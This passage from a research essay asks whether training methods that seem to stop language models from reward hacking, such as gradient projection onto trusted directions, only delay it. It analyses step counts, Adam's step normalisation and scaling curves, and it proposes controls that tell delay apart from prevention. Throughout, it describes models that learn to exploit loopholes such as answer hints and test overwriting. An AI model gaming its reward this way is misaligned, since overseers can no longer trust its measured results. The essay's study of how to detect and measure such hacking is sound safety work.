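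They also cut three datasets to 1,000 examples each. When they trained on these for three epochs, or about 190 steps, many more runs failed outright than on the full data. When they trained on the same 1,000 examples for as many steps as a full-dataset run, only one run failed across all three datasets. Too few training steps had caused most of the failures that earlier researchers blamed on a lack of data.

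Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning*, isolated the effect of training length by using the corrected Adam in every run. Their re-initialisation technique replaces the weights in BERT's top layers with random values before fine-tuning. With 1,000 examples, three epochs take 96 steps. For the longer runs, they used validation data to choose a length from 200 to 3,200 steps, then trained with 20 seeds.

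| Task | 3 epochs: plain / re-initialised | Longer: plain / re-initialised |
|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 52.2 / 66.4 | 67.5 / 68.8 |
| Are two questions duplicates? | 74.0 / 77.2 | 77.4 / 77.6 |
| Are two sentences paraphrases? | 80.5 / 84.6 | 83.8 / 86.0 |
| Is a sentence grammatical? | 45.9 / 47.6 | 48.8 / 48.4 |

Longer training removed nearly all of re-initialisation's advantage on three tasks and about half of it on paraphrases. Re-initialisation also made the training loss fall faster, so much of its apparent advantage in short runs came from faster learning. In a test of reward hacking, a short run instead favours methods that learn more slowly, because delayed hacking can look like prevention.

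### How slower learning can look like prevention

Suppose plain training starts hacking at step 90, and a projection leaves 40% of the useful part of each step. If the model follows the same path more slowly, hacking starts at about

90 / 0.4 = step 225

In a 200-step test, the projection would appear to prevent hacking. So would any other method that leaves less than 45% of the useful step, since 90/200 is 0.45. These numbers are close to those of the test-overwriting benchmark.

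In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on maths problems whose prompts gave away the answer, and varied how hard the hint was to use. A hint of "12", for example, could become "3×3+3". With the direct hint, the model reached almost full reward within a few steps. It took progressively longer with hints that needed one, two or three calculations, but still ended close to full reward in every case. The indirect hints only delayed hacking, though a shorter run could have suggested that they prevented it.

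### When Adam cancels the slowdown

A shorter gradient doesn't always mean a shorter step. Adam keeps a running average m of each parameter's gradient and a running average v of its square, and changes the parameter by

learning rate × m / (√v + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If a method multiplies every gradient by 0.4 from the start, both m and √v shrink to 40% and the step stays almost the same. Plain gradient descent has no such correction, so its steps would shrink to 40%.

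The cancellation depends on ε being small compared with the gradients. If a method cuts a parameter's typical gradient from about 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷, the step shrinks by about 8% with ε at 10⁻⁸, the value Adam's inventors suggested. With ε at 10⁻⁶, which Mosbach and colleagues used for BERT, it shrinks by about 82%. A method can also avoid the cancellation by shortening the step after Adam has computed it. A sudden change in the scaling avoids it too, but only until v adjusts, which takes hundreds of steps.

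Noise is probably the most important exception in reinforcement learning. Suppose a parameter's gradient has a steady part s and random noise ten times as large. The noise then determines v almost entirely. If a projection removes 60% of s and leaves the noise alone, the average step falls to about 40% of its original size, and Adam doesn't restore it. So a projection can slow learning under Adam if it removes a larger fraction of the signal than of the noise.

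### Trusted-direction projection

The method of Deng and colleagues keeps only the gradient along trusted directions and gives those directions weights that sum to one. The weights shrink the gradient, which by itself would slow learning under plain gradient descent, but Adam would cancel most of that shrinkage. Deng and colleagues don't name their optimiser, and neither do Wang and colleagues, whose loophole they use.

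The weights are unlikely to be the main cause of the result. The version with one direction keeps its whole component, while those with five and ten directions scale theirs down. If the scaling caused the delay, the one-direction version should have hacked first, but it didn't reach the hacking stage within 400 steps, while the other two stayed clean only until about step 200. The confinement to so few output directions is a more likely cause.

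The table of true rewards in that paper ends at two epochs, which favors the projection. If the stated batch size of 2,048 counts answers, each step covered 256 problems at eight answers per problem. An epoch was then about 95 steps, so two epochs end at about step 190. The versions with five and ten directions begin to hack soon afterwards. Deng and colleagues describe the effect as a delay, but a reader who looks only at the table sees that the projection kept its true reward while plain training lost all of it.

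Early stopping would also narrow that gap. A developer with a loophole-free test could have saved the plain model at its peak, which was less than 0.04 below the peak of the best projected run. The projection is more useful to a developer who has no such test and can't tell when to stop.

### Steps are a poor unit of training

Two runs with the same number of steps can train on very different numbers of answers. The test-overwriting benchmark used 256 answers per step, and with plain training the model starts to hack after roughly 90 steps, or 23,040 answers. The steering-vector study with the vampire placebo used the same loophole but only 32 answers per step, so its 60-step run covered 1,920 answers, a twelfth as many.

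Before training, the model used or tried the loophole about 0.09% of the time. At that rate, 23,040 answers would contain about 21 attempts on average. A sample of 1,920 answers would contain fewer than two on average and would have an 18% chance of containing none. Without the inserted hacks, a clean 60-step run would have been very weak evidence of prevention.

The same study's runs with different starting points used about 960 answers over 30 steps or about 1,280 over 40, so models in the longer runs had a third more training in which to learn the hack.

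The learning rate also matters. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) cut reinforcement learning to a tenth of the usual number of steps and raised the learning rate fivefold. After 50 steps, the model still beat two more elaborate methods on tests like those in training. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) took the weight change after 10% of training and extended it in the same direction. This model performed about as well as one trained normally to the 40% mark. How far the weights have moved can therefore be a better guide to progress than the number of steps.

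### Whether early rankings survive more compute

The largest study of this question so far, by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They found that a model's pass rate R on held-out maths problems follows an S-shaped curve as compute C grows:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

Here R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, M is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B is the steepness.

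Suppose two recipes start at 20% and both have B = 2. The first has a ceiling of 50% and reaches its midpoint at 1,000 GPU-hours. The second has a ceiling of 60% and reaches its midpoint at 3,000. The first leads 35% to 24% at 1,000 GPU-hours, but the second leads 57% to 50% at 10,000.

Khatri and colleagues saw such reversals in practice. Runs with small batches or tight limits on answer length led early but were later overtaken. Many other choices, such as how to normalise advantages, mainly changed the speed of learning and had little effect on the performance ceiling. Three repeats of one recipe suggested an error margin of about 0.02 on the ceiling, so smaller differences shouldn't count as real.

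The same curve can define delay and prevention. If R is the hack rate, prevention lowers the ceiling A, and delay raises the midpoint M. A run that ends well before its midpoint can't distinguish them, even with a fitted curve, because a hack rate that has stayed near zero contains almost no information about where it will end. Khatri and colleagues forecast the second half of a run from the first, but they left out the earliest part of training, and their pass rates were already rising steadily.

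Forecasts can be unreliable even for ordinary accuracy. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) derived conditions under which S-shaped curves should fit, but found that the curves' accuracy later in training depended on the mix of training data and the kind of test.

Extending a run sometimes changes the conclusion. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), short training mostly taught a model to format its answers properly. When the experimenters restarted from an apparent plateau and trained for 2,000 more steps at a constant learning rate, accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, scored leniently so that formatting mattered less. About 86% of the growth in the tracked internal features happened in the first 50 steps, but reasoning improved more slowly.

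In other cases the short run was long enough. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) compared two ways of rewarding a model that suggests ideas for solving maths problems. The main comparison stopped at 200 steps. When the runs were extended to 750 steps for one reward and 900 for the other, neither run rose clearly above its level at 200. There was also a late collapse, in which about 60% of the model's outputs grew long enough to hit the length limit.

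Models that score about the same after one stage of training can score very differently after the next. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming for about one, two or three epochs before reinforcement learning. At that point, the three versions solved 66.3%, 66.0% and 65.5% of problems within ten attempts. After reinforcement learning, their peak scores were 80.6%, 75.0% and 67.1%, averaged over three seeds. A DeepSeek model was resistant to this effect.

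Methods can also rank differently on larger models. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compared eight algorithms in about 240 runs, and the best one depended on the model's size, the task and how strictly the experimenters graded the answers.

### Tests that separate delay from prevention

The easiest remedy is to plot the hack rate against the total size of the weight change, or against the gain on the intended task, instead of against training steps. If projection only slows training, the curves with and without it will coincide. Task performance is usually the better axis, because a weight change can be large without affecting behaviour. It has to be measured on a test without the loophole, since successful hacks also raise the training reward.

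Projected runs also need to continue well past the step where plain training starts to hack. Projection might leave a tenth of each update's movement toward hacking, in which case hacking that would have begun at step 90 could begin at step 900. If runs that long aren't practical, the researcher can report the step at which each run began to hack and list the runs that didn't as "clean up to step 200", which is more accurate than reporting a hack rate of 0%.

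A third remedy is a learning-rate-matched control, which is a plain run slowed to match the projected one. If it also goes 200 steps without hacking, the choice of direction may have contributed nothing. If it starts hacking at step 225 and the projected run still hasn't by step 600, slower learning can't be the whole explanation. Under Adam, slowing the plain run requires lowering the learning rate itself, because shrinking the gradient barely changes the size of the steps. The safest approach is to record how far the weights move at each step of the projected run and give the plain run steps of the same length.

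A Stanford course report from 2025 used a control of this kind, though for a method that should speed up learning. The student trained a small model on number puzzles and dropped every group of answers that all received the same reward, since those answers have zero advantage. Averaging over only the remaining groups multiplies the gradient by 1/(1 − f), where f is the share of groups dropped, and f rose from about 22% to 60% during training. The student therefore also trained on all the groups with a learning rate that rose to match.

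The rising learning rate reproduced about 70% of the gain in accuracy measured during training. In a final test with the sampling settings intended for deployment, neither the filtering method nor the rising learning rate beat ordinary training. Ordinary training solved 54.5% of puzzles on the first attempt, the filtering method 52.6% and the rising learning rate 52.0%. Each figure comes from one run, so the order could be due to chance.

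The student's formula assumes plain gradient descent, but the course report doesn't name the optimiser. If it was Adam, it would mostly have cancelled the effect of the larger gradients on step size, and the controls would have taken longer steps than the method they were meant to match. This could explain why another control, with a constant doubled learning rate, drifted much further from the starting model than the filtering method did. The student attributes the difference to how filtering changes which problems the model learns from. Measuring the actual size of the steps would have shown which explanation was right.

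Researchers should fix the stopping rule before training and apply it to every method. Training can stop after a set number of answers, at a set level of task performance, or at the best score on held-out data. As with tuning, the rule can't rely on a perfect hack detector, because picking the last checkpoint before hacking starts would make almost any method look safe.

Delay can still be valuable if a method delays hacking more than it delays the intended learning. If a projection moves hacking from step 90 to step 225 and the model finishes learning to program by step 150, the developer has 75 steps in which to stop safely. If the projection slows both by the same factor, the developer could get the same model by training without it and stopping before step 90.
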